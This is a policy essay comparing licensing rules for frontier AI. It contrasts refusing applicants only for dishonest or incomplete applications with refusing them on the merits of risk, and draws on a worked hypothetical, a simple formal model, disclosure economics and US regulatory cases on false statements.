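# Whether a licensing authority should judge risk or only the honesty of the application, and what this means for frontier AI

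## Grounds for refusing a licence: honesty of the application and risk of the activity

A licence is official permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. Governments license the sale of medicines, radio transmission, gambling and financial advice, and since 2023 researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed licences for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Every licensing law has to set out when the authority may refuse an applicant. The law can allow refusal because the activity is too dangerous, or it can limit the authority to checking that the application is complete and truthful. Under the second approach, an applicant who answers every question fully and truthfully gets the licence even if the answers show that the activity is dangerous.

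Suppose two companies, Ashdown and Birchall, have each trained a model and want to release it. Their licence applications must include the results of every test for dangerous abilities. Ashdown's testers found that its model gives people with no laboratory training usable help in making a dangerous pathogen, and that the company's safeguards block only about half of requests for such help. Ashdown reports both findings accurately. Birchall's model can do nothing of the kind. One early test seemed to show it breaking into a secure network, but engineers traced the score to a fault in the scoring software and found no such ability when they repeated the test. To avoid questions about the early test, Birchall's managers leave it out and sign a statement that their list is complete.

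Under an integrity-only rule, the authority must grant any complete and honest application, whatever risk it reveals. It therefore licenses Ashdown, which releases a dangerous model, but may refuse Birchall, whose model is safe, because Birchall's managers lied. Under merits review, the authority judges for itself whether the activity is safe or beneficial enough to permit. It can then refuse Ashdown because of the pathogen result and license Birchall because the missing test doesn't change what Birchall's model can do.

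Merits review is weaker than the example suggests. If Ashdown had suppressed its result, as Birchall did, an authority that relied on the company's own tests would have had no reason to refuse the licence. How many dangerous models get through under each rule depends on how often applicants lie and how well the authority judges danger. A law can also combine the two kinds of ground, and no AI bill appears to make false statements the only ground for refusal.

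### Licence and registration

Registration requires a person to file information with an authority, which normally cannot refuse registration on the merits. The Scottish Government's *Guidance on instructing Counsel*, advice for officials who commission draft legislation, treats registration as closely related to licensing. It similarly describes a notification regime as one in which a person tells the regulator that they plan to carry on an activity, and the regulator has certain powers over that activity.

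A scheme's official name is not a reliable guide to whether it is licensing or registration. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives text), the general US statute on how federal agencies act, counts a "registration" as a form of "license", along with permits, certificates and charters. The UK tax authority runs a registration scheme in which its officers can refuse applicants. Two facts matter more than the name when classifying a scheme: whether the activity is lawful before the authority has decided, and on what grounds the authority can refuse an application.

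By that test, an integrity-only licence is close to registration. The authority collects truthful information but cannot refuse the licence because of any danger it finds there. The applicant still has to wait for permission, however, and can lose it by lying.

### Four grounds for refusal

An authority may refuse an application because it is incomplete, it contains a false statement, the applicant is unfit, or the risk is unacceptable. The first two are integrity grounds. They concern the application, and an authority can apply them without judging how dangerous the activity is.

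US drug law combines several kinds of grounds for refusal in a single list. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Refusal to approve an NDA* (new drug application) gives twenty reasons for which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may refuse an application. They include missing data on how the body absorbs the drug, an "untrue statement of a material fact", and test results that show the drug to be unsafe. The list contains no general test of the applicant's character, but the FDA may refuse an application if the company will not let officials inspect its facilities and records.

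An incomplete form is usually the least serious of these problems because the applicant can fix it. The Gambling Commission's *Consultation response* describes how the British regulator writes to tell the applicant what is missing and allows ten working days before rejecting the application. Under *Licensing procedure and offences*, which sets rules for licences granted by the UK Treasury, the Treasury need not consider an incomplete application but must tell the applicant what else it needs.

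Authorities treat a false statement more harshly. Under the FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), the agency ordinarily refuses an application when it finds that fraud has made the data unreliable, even if the company offers to replace the false data with true data. The company has to submit a new application and identify the false parts of the old one, and its chief executive or another top official should certify that the new one is truthful. The Code of Federal Regulations also lists an untrue statement of material fact among the grounds for withdrawing an existing approval.

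To refuse a licence for unacceptable risk, the authority has to judge the activity itself, and the law has to settle who loses when the evidence is unclear. The FDA may refuse a drug when tests show that it is unsafe, and also when they fail to show that it is safe, so the burden of proof is on the applicant. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024), an article critical of AI licensing, quotes a definition that imposes the same burden, under which an activity is unlawful until the applicant "has proven otherwise". Under an integrity-only rule, doubt about safety is not a ground for refusal. If Ashdown had run no tests and had truthfully written "none" on the form, it would still get its licence, unless the law required particular tests.

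### Why fitness lies between honesty and risk

A test of fitness concerns the applicant's character, competence, resources and record. It lies between honesty and risk because the authority uses evidence of the applicant's past behaviour to predict how safely the applicant will carry on the activity. The Financial Conduct Authority, a British financial regulator, made this kind of prediction explicit in its *Final Notice* (2022). The regulator refused an unnamed firm because it could not ensure that the firm would satisfy, and continue to satisfy, the conditions for permission.

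An applicant's past lies are evidence about both its honesty and the risk of its activity. Under the FDA's policy, fraud in one submission may cast doubt on a company's other submissions, and the agency generally postpones its scientific review until it has resolved that doubt. Afterwards it inspects the company again for evidence that the data are reliable (a matter of honesty) and that the company will follow good manufacturing practice (a matter of risk). The British tax authority's guidance, *Fit and proper test*, makes the link more directly, because an applicant who deliberately gives false or incomplete information fails the test of fitness and faces refusal, or revocation if the officers find out later. Under the *Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006*, the British communications regulator Ofcom may refuse an applicant who withholds information it reasonably needs to satisfy itself that the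 applicant can comply with the licence.

An authority learns from Birchall's lie that its managers hide awkward results, though it learns nothing about how dangerous the model is. It may reasonably wonder whether they would report a failed safeguard after release. That is a respectable reason to refuse a licence, and it concerns future risk. But the same ground, the applicant's fitness, would also let an authority refuse Ashdown, on the theory that no responsible company would try to release such a model. Anyone drafting an integrity-only rule therefore has to leave fitness out or restrict it to falsehoods already proved.

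### Must grant, or may grant

A list of grounds constrains an authority only if the authority must follow it. Some laws require the authority to grant a licence to anyone who meets the listed conditions, and a rejected applicant who meets them can ask a court to enforce that duty. Under other laws, the authority "may" grant a licence, so it can still refuse when the application is in order. The Treasury has this discretion under its rules, and may even grant a licence to someone who never applied.

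An integrity-only rule has to oblige the authority to grant the licence, because an authority with a general discretion could refuse Ashdown for being dangerous. But the duty to grant does not by itself take risk out of the decision. A legislature could require the authority to license every model that scores below a fixed level on a named test of how much it helps with weapons. The authority would have no choice, but the decision would still depend on risk, which the legislature would have judged in advance.

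Letting an authority choose whether to refuse dishonest applicants undermines an honesty-only test less than letting it refuse honest ones. An authority that "may" refuse a dishonest applicant, as the FDA may, can overlook a trivial untruth, but it cannot use that discretion to refuse an applicant who has told the whole truth.

### Which falsehoods count

The knowledge standard is what the applicant must have known or intended for a false statement to count against it. The FDA's list refers simply to an untrue statement, the Treasury's rules make it an offence to knowingly supply false information, and the tax authority's officers look for an intention to mislead. If a clerk at Birchall had left out the early test by accident, the company would have a defence against a charge of knowing or deliberate falsehood, but perhaps none under a rule that covers any untrue statement.

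Materiality is how much a false statement must matter to the decision before it has legal effect. Birchall would argue that a faulty score could not have changed the decision. The authority might reply that it would have wanted to check the explanation itself. Which of them is right depends on the legal test the courts apply.

A duty of candour requires the applicant to volunteer relevant facts and correct earlier statements, as well as not to lie. One of the FDA's twenty reasons for refusal works this way, allowing the agency to refuse if a company leaves out, without explanation, a study it sponsored or other pertinent information it has received from any source. Without a duty like this, a developer could truthfully answer every question on a badly drafted form and still not disclose its most alarming finding.

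### How certification turns risk into a question of truth

The line between honesty and risk depends on what the applicant has to state. Ashdown can truthfully list its tests and their results. But suppose the form also required it to certify "that its safeguards are adequate to prevent the model from helping anyone make a biological weapon." Ashdown's safeguards stop about half of the requests, so its managers would seem to be making a false statement if they signed, and would leave the form incomplete if they didn't. The authority could refuse the licence on integrity grounds either way, and the integrity-only rule would no longer protect honest applicants with dangerous models.

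The wording of the certificate determines who judges the risk. If it states that the safeguards blocked at least 99 per cent of requests in a named test, the authority can check that against the test records. Whoever chose the 99 per cent figure has already decided how much risk is tolerable. If the certificate states only that the safeguards are "adequate", that decision is still open. The authority must work out what adequacy requires before it can call the certificate false, so it is in effect conducting a merits review.

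Under a strict knowledge standard, only a knowing falsehood counts as dishonest, so Ashdown passes the honesty test if its managers sincerely believed that blocking half of the requests was enough. The authority then has to investigate what the managers believed. An overconfident developer also does better than a cautious one with an identical model, and a licensing law has no obvious reason to reward overconfidence.

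The FDA asks a company with a history of fraud to certify that its new application is truthful and accurate. A framework for AI company charters that US congresswoman Pramila Jayapal released in October 2026 would go further by having executives sign certifications of safety and compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework would also require federal approval of high-risk systems before release.

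Checking whether an application is complete can also involve judging risk. The FDA may refuse when it has "insufficient information" to determine whether a drug is safe. Deciding how much information is sufficient requires some idea of how dangerous the product might be, even though the refusal resembles an objection to an incomplete form. Under such a clause, an authority that disliked Ashdown's model could keep requesting further studies for years without ever refusing on the merits. An integrity-only rule would need a fixed list of what a complete application contains.

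### Training and deployment

What an AI developer can honestly state also depends on when it has to apply. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes training as starting from random numbers and running vast amounts of data through the model on thousands of specialised chips until it can write software or solve mathematical problems. Deployment comes later, when the developer puts the trained model to use through a website or another interface, or publishes it for anyone to download. A developer would need a deployment licence before doing either, and so before the public has access to the model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) compares such a licence to those for other high-risk activities, but warns that it may be inadequate alone, because someone may steal or leak a model before its release. This is the case for a training licence, which is permission to begin or continue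 training a model above a set threshold. The campaign group ControlAI proposes one for models that take more than 10^25 arithmetical operations to train. Smith points out that a law could also require a licence only for deployment, but make it depend on how safely the developer had trained the model.

A company that applies for a licence to deploy a model has a finished model and test results, and it can describe them honestly or dishonestly. Before training, most of what a company can write about the model's abilities is a forecast, and a forecast that turns out wrong is not dishonest if the company believed it.

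## A model of what each rule lets through

Besides honest but dangerous applicants like Ashdown and safe but dishonest ones like Birchall, a real authority would deal with many applicants who combine these traits in every other way. A small formal model can show how many dangerous licences the authority would grant under each rule. The model's numbers are illustrative, not real-world estimates.

Let D be the number of applications for dangerous AI models. A share l of these applicants lie about the danger, and the authority detects each lie with probability d. Merits review catches a dangerous model with probability sH if the applicant is honest and sL if the applicant lies. Normally sL is lower than sH, because a liar has hidden the evidence.

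Under an integrity-only rule, the authority stops only the liars it detects. The number of dangerous licences it grants is

D(1 − l·d).

Under merits review alone, some liars and some honest applicants get past the reviewers, and the number is

D[l(1 − sL) + (1 − l)(1 − sH)].

If the authority can refuse on either ground, a liar has to escape both checks, and the number is

D[l(1 − d)(1 − sL) + (1 − l)(1 − sH)].

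Suppose 100 companies apply and ten of them have dangerous models. Three of the ten lie (l = 0.3), and the authority detects half of all lies (d = 0.5). Merits review catches 70 per cent of the honest dangerous applicants (sH = 0.7) and 30 per cent of the lying ones (sL = 0.3). Under the integrity-only rule, the authority grants 8.5 dangerous licences on average, because all seven honest dangerous applicants get one and so do half of the three liars. Merits review alone lowers the average to 4.2, and using both grounds lowers it to 3.15.

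Merits review also wrongly refuses some safe applicants. If reviewers refuse 10 per cent of the 90 safe applicants, they keep nine safe models off the market and prevent 4.3 dangerous licences. Ignoring the cost of review, merits review alone is better than the integrity-only rule when one dangerous licence does more harm than about 2.1 wrongful refusals (9 divided by 4.3). If the cost of reviewing all 100 applications equalled the harm from two more wrongful refusals, this break-even figure would rise to about 2.6.

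The integrity-only rule also keeps some safe models off the market, as Birchall's case shows. If 5 per cent of the safe applicants lied and the authority caught half of them, it would refuse 2.25 safe models, and the break-even figure would fall from 2.1 to about 1.6.

### Which inputs drive the result

The table changes one assumption at a time. The first three columns of figures give the number of dangerous licences. The last column gives how many wrongful refusals one dangerous licence must outweigh before merits review alone is better than the integrity-only rule.

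| Assumption | Integrity-only | Merits review alone | Both | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 8.5 | 4.2 | 3.15 | 2.1 |
| Authority detects every lie (d = 1) | 7 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 80% of dangerous applicants lie (l = 0.8) | 6 | 6.2 | 3.4 | None |
| Weak merits review (sH = 0.3, sL = 0.1) | 8.5 | 7.6 | 6.25 | 10 |
| Reviewers wrongly refuse 30% of safe applicants | 8.5 | 4.2 | 3.15 | 6.3 |
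| One application in 100 is dangerous (D = 1) | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.315 | 23 |

Better lie detection does little for the integrity-only rule, because even an authority that caught every liar would license the seven honest applicants with dangerous models. With the original detection rates, the integrity-only rule lets through fewer dangerous models than merits review only if more than about 78 per cent of applicants with dangerous models lie. If the authority is no better at detecting lies than at spotting the danger they conceal, the integrity-only rule never lets through fewer dangerous models than merits review.

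The break-even figure depends heavily on how rare dangerous models are. If only one application in 100 is for a dangerous model, reviewers still wrongly refuse safe models at the same rate but have much less danger to prevent. Whether 23 wrongful refusals are acceptable depends on how much harm a "dangerous" model would do. They would be easy to justify if they prevented an epidemic, but perhaps not if they prevented only a slight increase in online fraud.

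Adding an integrity ground to merits review reduces the number of dangerous licences in every row, and no honest applicant loses a licence as a result. The formula may overstate the gain because it treats the two checks as independent, when the same inspection of a company's test records might expose both the lie and the danger. If merits review caught only liars whom the authority would have detected anyway, the combined figure would be 3.6 instead of 3.15.

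### Who would lie

So far the share of liars has been the same under every rule, but applicants would adapt to the rule they face. Under an integrity-only rule, an honest applicant with a dangerous model is certain to get a licence, and lying can only put that licence at risk. If all ten dangerous applicants care only about the licence, they all tell the truth and the authority has to license all ten.

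Merits review alone has the opposite effect, because a dangerous applicant has a 30 per cent chance of a licence if it is honest and 70 per cent if it lies. If all ten lie, seven get through. If the authority can refuse a licence on either ground, a liar's chance falls to 35 per cent, still slightly better than an honest applicant's. Once the authority detects more than about 57 per cent of lies, honesty becomes the better choice, and only three dangerous models get through. A fine for lying, or a ban on reapplying, would make honesty the better choice at a lower detection rate.

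The integrity-only rule therefore stops the least danger when it makes applicants most honest. It might still be worth having for the information they disclose. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds self-reporting to a model in which an authority catches only some of the people who cause harm. Self-reporting saves enforcement resources in this model because the authority doesn't have to detect those who come forward. But people who report still face a sanction, which is certain instead of depending on whether they are caught. A company that reports a dangerous model under an integrity-only rule faces no sanction from the licensing authority. The authority doesn't have to spend resources finding the danger, but the company has no more reason than before to avoid creating it.

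If the authority publishes applications, Ashdown has a reason to hide its pathogen result from customers, journalists and people who might sue, even though the authority can't refuse it a licence over that result. So some companies would still lie under an integrity-only rule, and publication might have some of the same effects as refusal under merits review.

### Why silence usually counts against a seller

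Economists have identified conditions under which a ban on lying is enough to make people disclose the whole truth. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may say as little as he likes, but may not lie. If he says there are at least six, buyers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. Since buyers assume the lowest number consistent with what he says, he does best by stating the exact number.

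*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached a similar result for persuasion games, such as a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator. The firm can conceal data but cannot misreport it. If communication costs nothing and the regulator can detect that the firm has withheld something, the regulator assumes that the missing data is very unfavourable, so the firm does best to disclose everything.

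Both results depend on the listener being free to act on its suspicions. Grossman's buyer can pay less for a box with a vague label. Under an integrity-only rule, however, an authority that suspects the worst must still grant the licence if the form is complete, so Ashdown loses nothing by being vague. Under merits review, the authority can treat a gap in the evidence as a sign of danger and refuse. Ashdown then has a reason to fill the gap if its results are good, and gains nothing by staying silent if they are bad.

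Milgrom's result holds only if the authority, however suspicious, can detect withholding, but perhaps nobody outside Birchall knows that the early test took place.

Inconclusive tests cause another problem. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests sometimes fail to give a clear answer. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, so the buyer can't tell whether a silent seller got bad results or learned nothing. Suppose that ten of 100 AI models are dangerous and that a fifth of all tests are inconclusive. The 72 developers with clear good results announce them. The other 28 stay silent, and ten of those have dangerous models. Refusing all 28 would turn away 18 safe models, while licensing them all would let through every dangerous one.

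### The incentive not to test

Grossman concludes that the seller "discloses the truth when he knows it". That condition matters for licensing because a developer can often choose whether to find out. A developer that has never tested whether its model can help with pathogens can truthfully state that it knows of no such ability.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model is dangerous, and expects that a bad result, once public, would cost it $500 million in lost customers and lawsuits. Running the test then costs it $50 million on average, plus the price of the test. Skipping the test costs it nothing at the licensing stage, so it has a financial reason not to test. If the law punishes only knowing falsehood, skipping the test also avoids the risk that a manager will see a bad result and be tempted to lie about it.

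Developers have other reasons to test. A customer may insist on it, and a developer that finds a fault before release can repair it. These reasons may be strong enough in practice, but the honesty rule itself discourages testing.

In the model, a dangerous applicant that has not tested counts as honest. If five of the ten never tested, and the other five lie and get caught at the original rates, the integrity-only rule lets through 9.25 dangerous models. The result under merits review depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the authority refuses anyone who hasn't tested, it stops all five untested models and lets through 2.1 of the others. If it presumes untested models are safe, it lets through 7.1, and developers have the same incentive not to test as under the integrity-only rule.

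*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models how companies develop products and submit them for approval. In this model too, a company with a poor product is tempted to apply after little testing when experiments are expensive. The regulator expects this and rejects more of the early applications. An integrity-only authority could not do this. The law could instead require particular tests as part of a complete application, but its drafters would have to foresee which tests would matter.

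### Vague answers

A developer that has tested its model can avoid lying about the results by being vague. In Milgrom's model, a truthful report is any range of possibilities that includes the truth, and the range can be so wide that it rules nothing out. Ashdown might write that its model "may provide some assistance with certain biological tasks." That is true both of a model that can only explain photosynthesis and of one that can help make a pathogen.

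Some statements are too vague to check. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because "best" has no definite meaning. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts two approaches to communication. In the theory of Grossman and Milgrom, people can withhold information but not lie. In the second approach, which began with Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), speakers face no direct penalty for saying one thing instead of another. Economists call this cheap talk. A licence application has elements of both. An applicant can lose its licence over a false test score if the authority finds the records, but a claim that safeguards are "robust" is close to cheap talk.

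Cheap talk can still carry some information. Crawford and Sobel showed that a better-informed sender in effect reveals only the range in which its information lies, and that the receiver learns more when the two sides' interests are closer. A developer that would prefer not to release a dangerous model therefore has some reason to give the authority a useful warning, but if a developer wants the licence whatever the danger, it will say whatever gets it the licence, and the authority will learn nothing from it.

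Vagueness therefore weakens both rules. An unclear statement is hard to prove false, so a lie is less likely to be detected. Merits review is also less likely to catch the danger, but under that rule the authority can ask for a precise answer and refuse the application if it doesn't get one. An integrity-only rule instead needs precise questions from the start.

### Who applies in the first place

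The rule also affects the number of dangerous applications, because developers consider the likely outcome when deciding whether to apply. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a company knows more than the regulator about its product, runs experiments whose results everyone can see, and then either applies or gives up. Experiments and applications both cost money. The regulator wants a higher standard of quality than the company does, and can only accept or reject an application.

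Companies with poor enough results give up before applying, so the regulator deters the worst products without having to refuse them. But it cannot reliably tell good products from those that fall just below its standard, so it approves some bad products (Type I errors) and rejects some good ones (Type II errors).

The original calculation leaves out this deterrent effect. If four of the ten dangerous developers stayed away because they expected merits review to catch them, the number of dangerous licences would fall from 4.2 to about 2.5. An integrity-only rule gives an honest developer no such reason to stay away. But review might also discourage good applicants. In an extended version of Carpenter and Ting's model, a company might abandon a potentially good product after one early failure. If ten of the 90 safe developers stayed away and reviewers wrongly refused 10 per cent of the rest,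 the public would lose 18 safe models, and the break-even figure would be about three.

Making applications expensive is a poor substitute for careful review. In the same model, a higher cost of applying leads to more bad approvals, because the regulator takes a company's willingness to pay as a sign of quality and accepts more of what it receives. The model assumes that all experiments are public, which is a large limitation here. It shows how companies choose when to test and apply, but not how they might lie about what they found.

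### Predictability and favouritism

Supporters of an integrity-only rule can argue that companies need to know whether they can get a licence before they invest. A developer that has spent $1 billion on training loses $100 million on average if it faces a 10 per cent chance of a wrongful and final refusal and has no other use for the model. An honest developer faces no such risk under an integrity-only rule, and this advantage grows with the number of mistakes that reviewers make. But the rule gives Ashdown the same certainty. A legislature could give safe developers much of that certainty by publishing a pass mark for a named test.

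A second argument is that an official who may ask only whether a statement is true has less room for favouritism and for capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. An official who judges whether a model is "safe enough" can excuse a friend and refuse the friend's competitor, and it may be hard to prove in court that the judgment was dishonest.

In the model, favouritism has to be severe before merits review lets through more danger than the integrity-only rule. Suppose four of the ten dangerous applicants are favoured companies and the authority licenses all four. Adding the other dangerous applicants who get past the reviewers brings the total to about 6.5 dangerous licences, compared with 8.5 under the integrity-only rule. The greater harm may be to safe competitors. If the authority also refused 30 per cent of safe applicants to protect its favourites,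 it would turn away 27 safe models, and the break-even figure would rise to nearly 14.

An integrity-only rule would reduce this danger but not remove it. The authority would still choose whose records to audit, and a long application almost always contains some error. If trivial errors count as false statements, an official can find a reason to refuse nearly anyone. The argument from favouritism therefore best supports a rule that covers only knowing and material falsehoods, which is also the hardest rule to enforce.

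### A regulator that knows less than the applicant

The best argument for an integrity-only rule may be that developers understand their models better than officials do. If reviewers do little better than guessing, they refuse safe models without stopping many dangerous ones. In the table's row for weak merits review, review is worthwhile only if licensing one dangerous model does more harm than wrongly refusing ten safe ones.

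But an ignorant authority is also bad at detecting lies. To show that a test score is false, it needs access to the records and someone who can interpret them. When the applicant is honest, the authority depends much less on its own knowledge. Ashdown has already reported that its model helps people to make a pathogen, so the reviewers don't have to discover it. If merits review caught no liars (sL = 0) and the other values stayed at their original levels, it would let through 5.1 dangerous models, still well below 8.5. The argument is much stronger where nobody, including the developer, can say what a test result means for safety.

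Reviewers may also change what developers work on. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, studied government agencies whose overseer can only veto their new regulations. The agencies put too much effort into work the overseer could observe and too little into work it couldn't. A developer facing merits review might similarly produce an impressive safety report and neglect the less visible work of making the model safe. The study is about agencies, not companies, so it supports this worry only by analogy.

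If officials know too little to judge danger in advance, the law can leave the decision to developers and make them pay for any harm afterwards. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability is favoured when companies know more about the risk than the authority does, but regulation may still be better if they couldn't pay for the harm or if nobody would sue.

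*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows why the threat of a lawsuit can leave a company taking too little care. A company spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as it spends more. If an accident would do harm h, society is best off when the company minimises x + p(x)h. But after an accident the company faces a lawsuit only with probability q, and it can pay no more than its assets, y. It therefore minimises x + p(x)·q·min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Suppose a developer with $2 billion could cause $20 billion of harm and would have a 50 per cent chance of facing a lawsuit. It would take only as much care as if the harm were $1 billion, a twentieth of the true figure.

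The regulator in Shavell's model cannot observe how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard of care for all of them, based on the average. Companies with below-average risks then spend too much on care, and the others spend too little. Using regulation and liability together is generally best. The standard can then be lower than under regulation alone, because the threat of lawsuits leads the riskier companies to do more than the standard requires. When companies have too few assets or are too unlikely to be sued, liability adds nothing to regulation. An integrity-only licence is weakest in this situation, because the authority cannot stop a dangerous release and the courts cannot make the developer pay for most of the harm.

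Shavell also extends the model to a regulator that knows something about the risk that companies don't. This regulator can correct for companies' tendency to take too little care when they underestimate the danger. An AI licensing authority might have such knowledge if it had seen confidential test results from several developers, or intelligence about people trying to make biological weapons. Under an integrity-only rule, it could not use that knowledge to refuse a licence.

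## Court rulings on false statements in applications

In the formal model, applicants either lie or don't, but real cases are harder to classify. An applicant may make a false statement they believe, lie about a fact that makes no difference, or omit a fact the authority needs. US courts have let broadcasting and nuclear regulators act in all three situations. In citizenship and patent cases, they have required much stronger proof before someone can lose their citizenship or patent over a false statement.

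### A lie that made no difference

WOKO, a radio station in Albany, New York, needed a new licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator. Pickard, a vice-president of the Columbia Broadcasting Company, and his family owned 24 per cent of the station. He had received the shares in return for helping the station join Columbia's network, lending it Columbia's engineers and supplying a grand piano. To keep his colleagues at Columbia from finding out, the station told the FCC and its predecessor for about twelve years that other people held the shares. Its general manager gave false testimony to support the story.

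The FCC refused to renew the licence, though it did not find that the hidden shareholding had influenced any of its decisions or that it would have acted differently had it known the truth. A court of appeals overturned the refusal, partly for this reason, but the Supreme Court sided with the FCC in *Federal Communications Commission v. WOKO, Inc* (1946). "The fact of concealment may be more significant than the facts concealed", the court explained, because a pointless deception also shows a willingness to deceive. The court added that the FCC could have rejected the application if WOKO had openly refused to name its shareholders. It would be strange if supplying false names instead gave the station a stronger claim to a licence.

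WOKO also argued that the refusal hurt innocent people, since nobody had shown that the holders of just over half the shares knew of the deception. The court replied that the FCC could consider this, but that shareholders often suffer for the conduct of the managers they choose. The FCC's greater leniency with other stations did not change the outcome, because leniency had apparently failed to discourage deception. The court also held that refusing a licence over a deliberate falsehood is not a punishment, even if it causes a loss.

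The ruling allows the FCC to refuse a licence for deception but does not require it to, and the court accepted that the FCC might reasonably have overlooked the deception because of the station's good service. The FCC had this choice because Congress had told it to decide whether a licence would serve the public interest. A dissenting judge in the court of appeals thought the case depended on whether that power was broad enough to cover refusal for repeated false swearing (opinion reprinted by the broadcasters' association, NAB 1946). An authority required to grant complete and honest applications would have no such general power, so its statute would have to make deception a ground for refusal.

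Under the WOKO rule, Birchall could not keep its licence by proving that the test it left out was faulty and the model was safe. Its managers knew the list of tests was incomplete when they signed the statement. But the ruling concerned deliberate deception, and would not by itself justify refusing a licence to a company because its clerk had lost a page.

The D.C. Circuit (1980), a federal appeals court in Washington, was similarly strict with WADECO, a company that wanted to build a television station. WADECO had misrepresented some significant information and withheld other information. It argued that the FCC should only have counted this against it when comparing it with its rival, the existing licence holder. The court upheld the FCC's decision to disqualify WADECO completely.

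### The duty of candour

A year later, the same court had to decide how much information an applicant must volunteer. RKO General owned television stations in Boston, Los Angeles and New York, and belonged to the tyre manufacturer General Tire. In December 1975 a rival for the Boston licence asked the FCC to investigate claims that General Tire had bribed officials and kept secret accounts. RKO replied in January that the charges had "no factual or legal foundation". In February the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, opened a formal investigation of General Tire. General Tire described the SEC's preliminary findings to its shareholders that month, but RKO did not tell the FCC about them until May. In 1977 General Tire published a report admitting to widespread misconduct.

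In *RKO General, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1981), RKO argued that its statements had been technically correct and that nobody had shown they misled the FCC. The D.C. Circuit found the first argument irrelevant, because the question was "not so much what RKO said as what it had failed to say". An FCC rule required applicants to report, within 30 days, any substantial change that might affect a pending decision, whether or not the form asked about it. The court answered the second argument by quoting the Supreme Court's decision in *WOKO*.

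The court justified this duty of candour by the regulator's workload. The FCC could not investigate every application, because it licensed more than 10,000 stations and each had to apply for renewal every three years. A licence applicant has to supply the facts the authority needs, unlike a defendant in a private lawsuit, who may make the other side prove its case.

The court did not require proof that RKO's officials knew of misconduct by their parent company, General Tire, or intended to mislead anyone. Whether RKO was protecting General Tire or General Tire was hiding the facts from RKO, the FCC did not get the information. The court also did not accept legal advice to keep quiet as an excuse. Applied to AI, this would mean that a developer could not defend an incomplete application by showing that its safety team had never told the managers who signed it about a bad result.

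The court rejected much of the FCC's decision, however. The FCC had also disqualified RKO for knowingly filing inaccurate financial reports. RKO had denied under oath that it knew they were inaccurate, and the court held that the FCC could not reject that denial without a hearing at which witnesses could testify. The FCC had also relied on RKO's practice, in the early 1960s, of linking General Tire's purchases to sales of advertising on RKO's stations. The court refused to let the FCC apply a new standard to conduct that had ended almost fifteen years earlier. Only the lack of candour was enough to support the refusal, because the FCC could establish it by comparing RKO's filings with General Tire's later admissions.

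But the court called its ruling narrow. An agency may skip a formal hearing on candour only if the misconduct took place directly before it and is undeniable, and the applicant knows the charge and has had a chance to answer it. The FCC therefore had to reconsider the Los Angeles and New York licences separately, although it could give the Boston finding whatever weight it thought right. The D.C. Circuit (1993) later upheld another disqualification for lack of candour, even though the FCC had not formally listed candour as an issue.

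The FCC's present rule on truthfulness dates from 2003 and was still in force in August 2026, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Truthful and accurate statements to the Commission* (2003). An applicant must not intentionally give incorrect material information in any written or oral statement of fact, or intentionally omit material information needed to keep the statement from being misleading. For written statements, the applicant must also have a reasonable basis for believing that what it states is correct and not misleading.

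The FCC explained in the Federal Register (2003) that the second standard requires reasonable diligence, including steps to find out whether a written statement is true. The commission thought this justified because people who prepare written statements for investigations and for decisions about specific facts are on "heightened notice" that they need a reasonable basis for what they write. Under this rule, Birchall would be in breach if its managers had signed the list without asking the engineers, even if they had sincerely believed it was complete. An honest mistake after a proper search would not be a breach.

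The 2003 rule is narrower than WOKO in one respect, because the FCC limited it to material information and excluded insignificant errors. It also covers omissions only if they make another statement incorrect or misleading. A company that says nothing about a subject does not break the rule, though it may still break a separate duty to volunteer information, as RKO did. A false statement can also be a crime, but only if there was intent or knowledge. The FCC lists fines and up to five years in prison among the possible penalties.

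### False statements without intent

Nuclear law goes furthest in holding honest applicants liable for false statements. Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act, codified in the U.S. Code under *Revocation of licenses*, allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revoke a licence for "any material false statement in the application". The section contains no wording on whether the applicant must have known that the statement was false.

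Between 1968 and 1973, the Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) made statements to the regulator about the geology of the site of the North Anna nuclear power station in Virginia, where there turned out to be a geological fault. Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975) reports that a licensing board found twelve material false statements and fined the company $60,000, part of the most severe penalties in the board's history. After appeals within the agency, seven false statements and a fine of $32,500 remained.

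An appeal board had ruled in a separate case that VEPCO's site was stable and that the plant could operate without undue risk. Everyone also agreed that VEPCO had believed its statements and had not meant to deceive the regulator. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, still upheld the fine in *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978).

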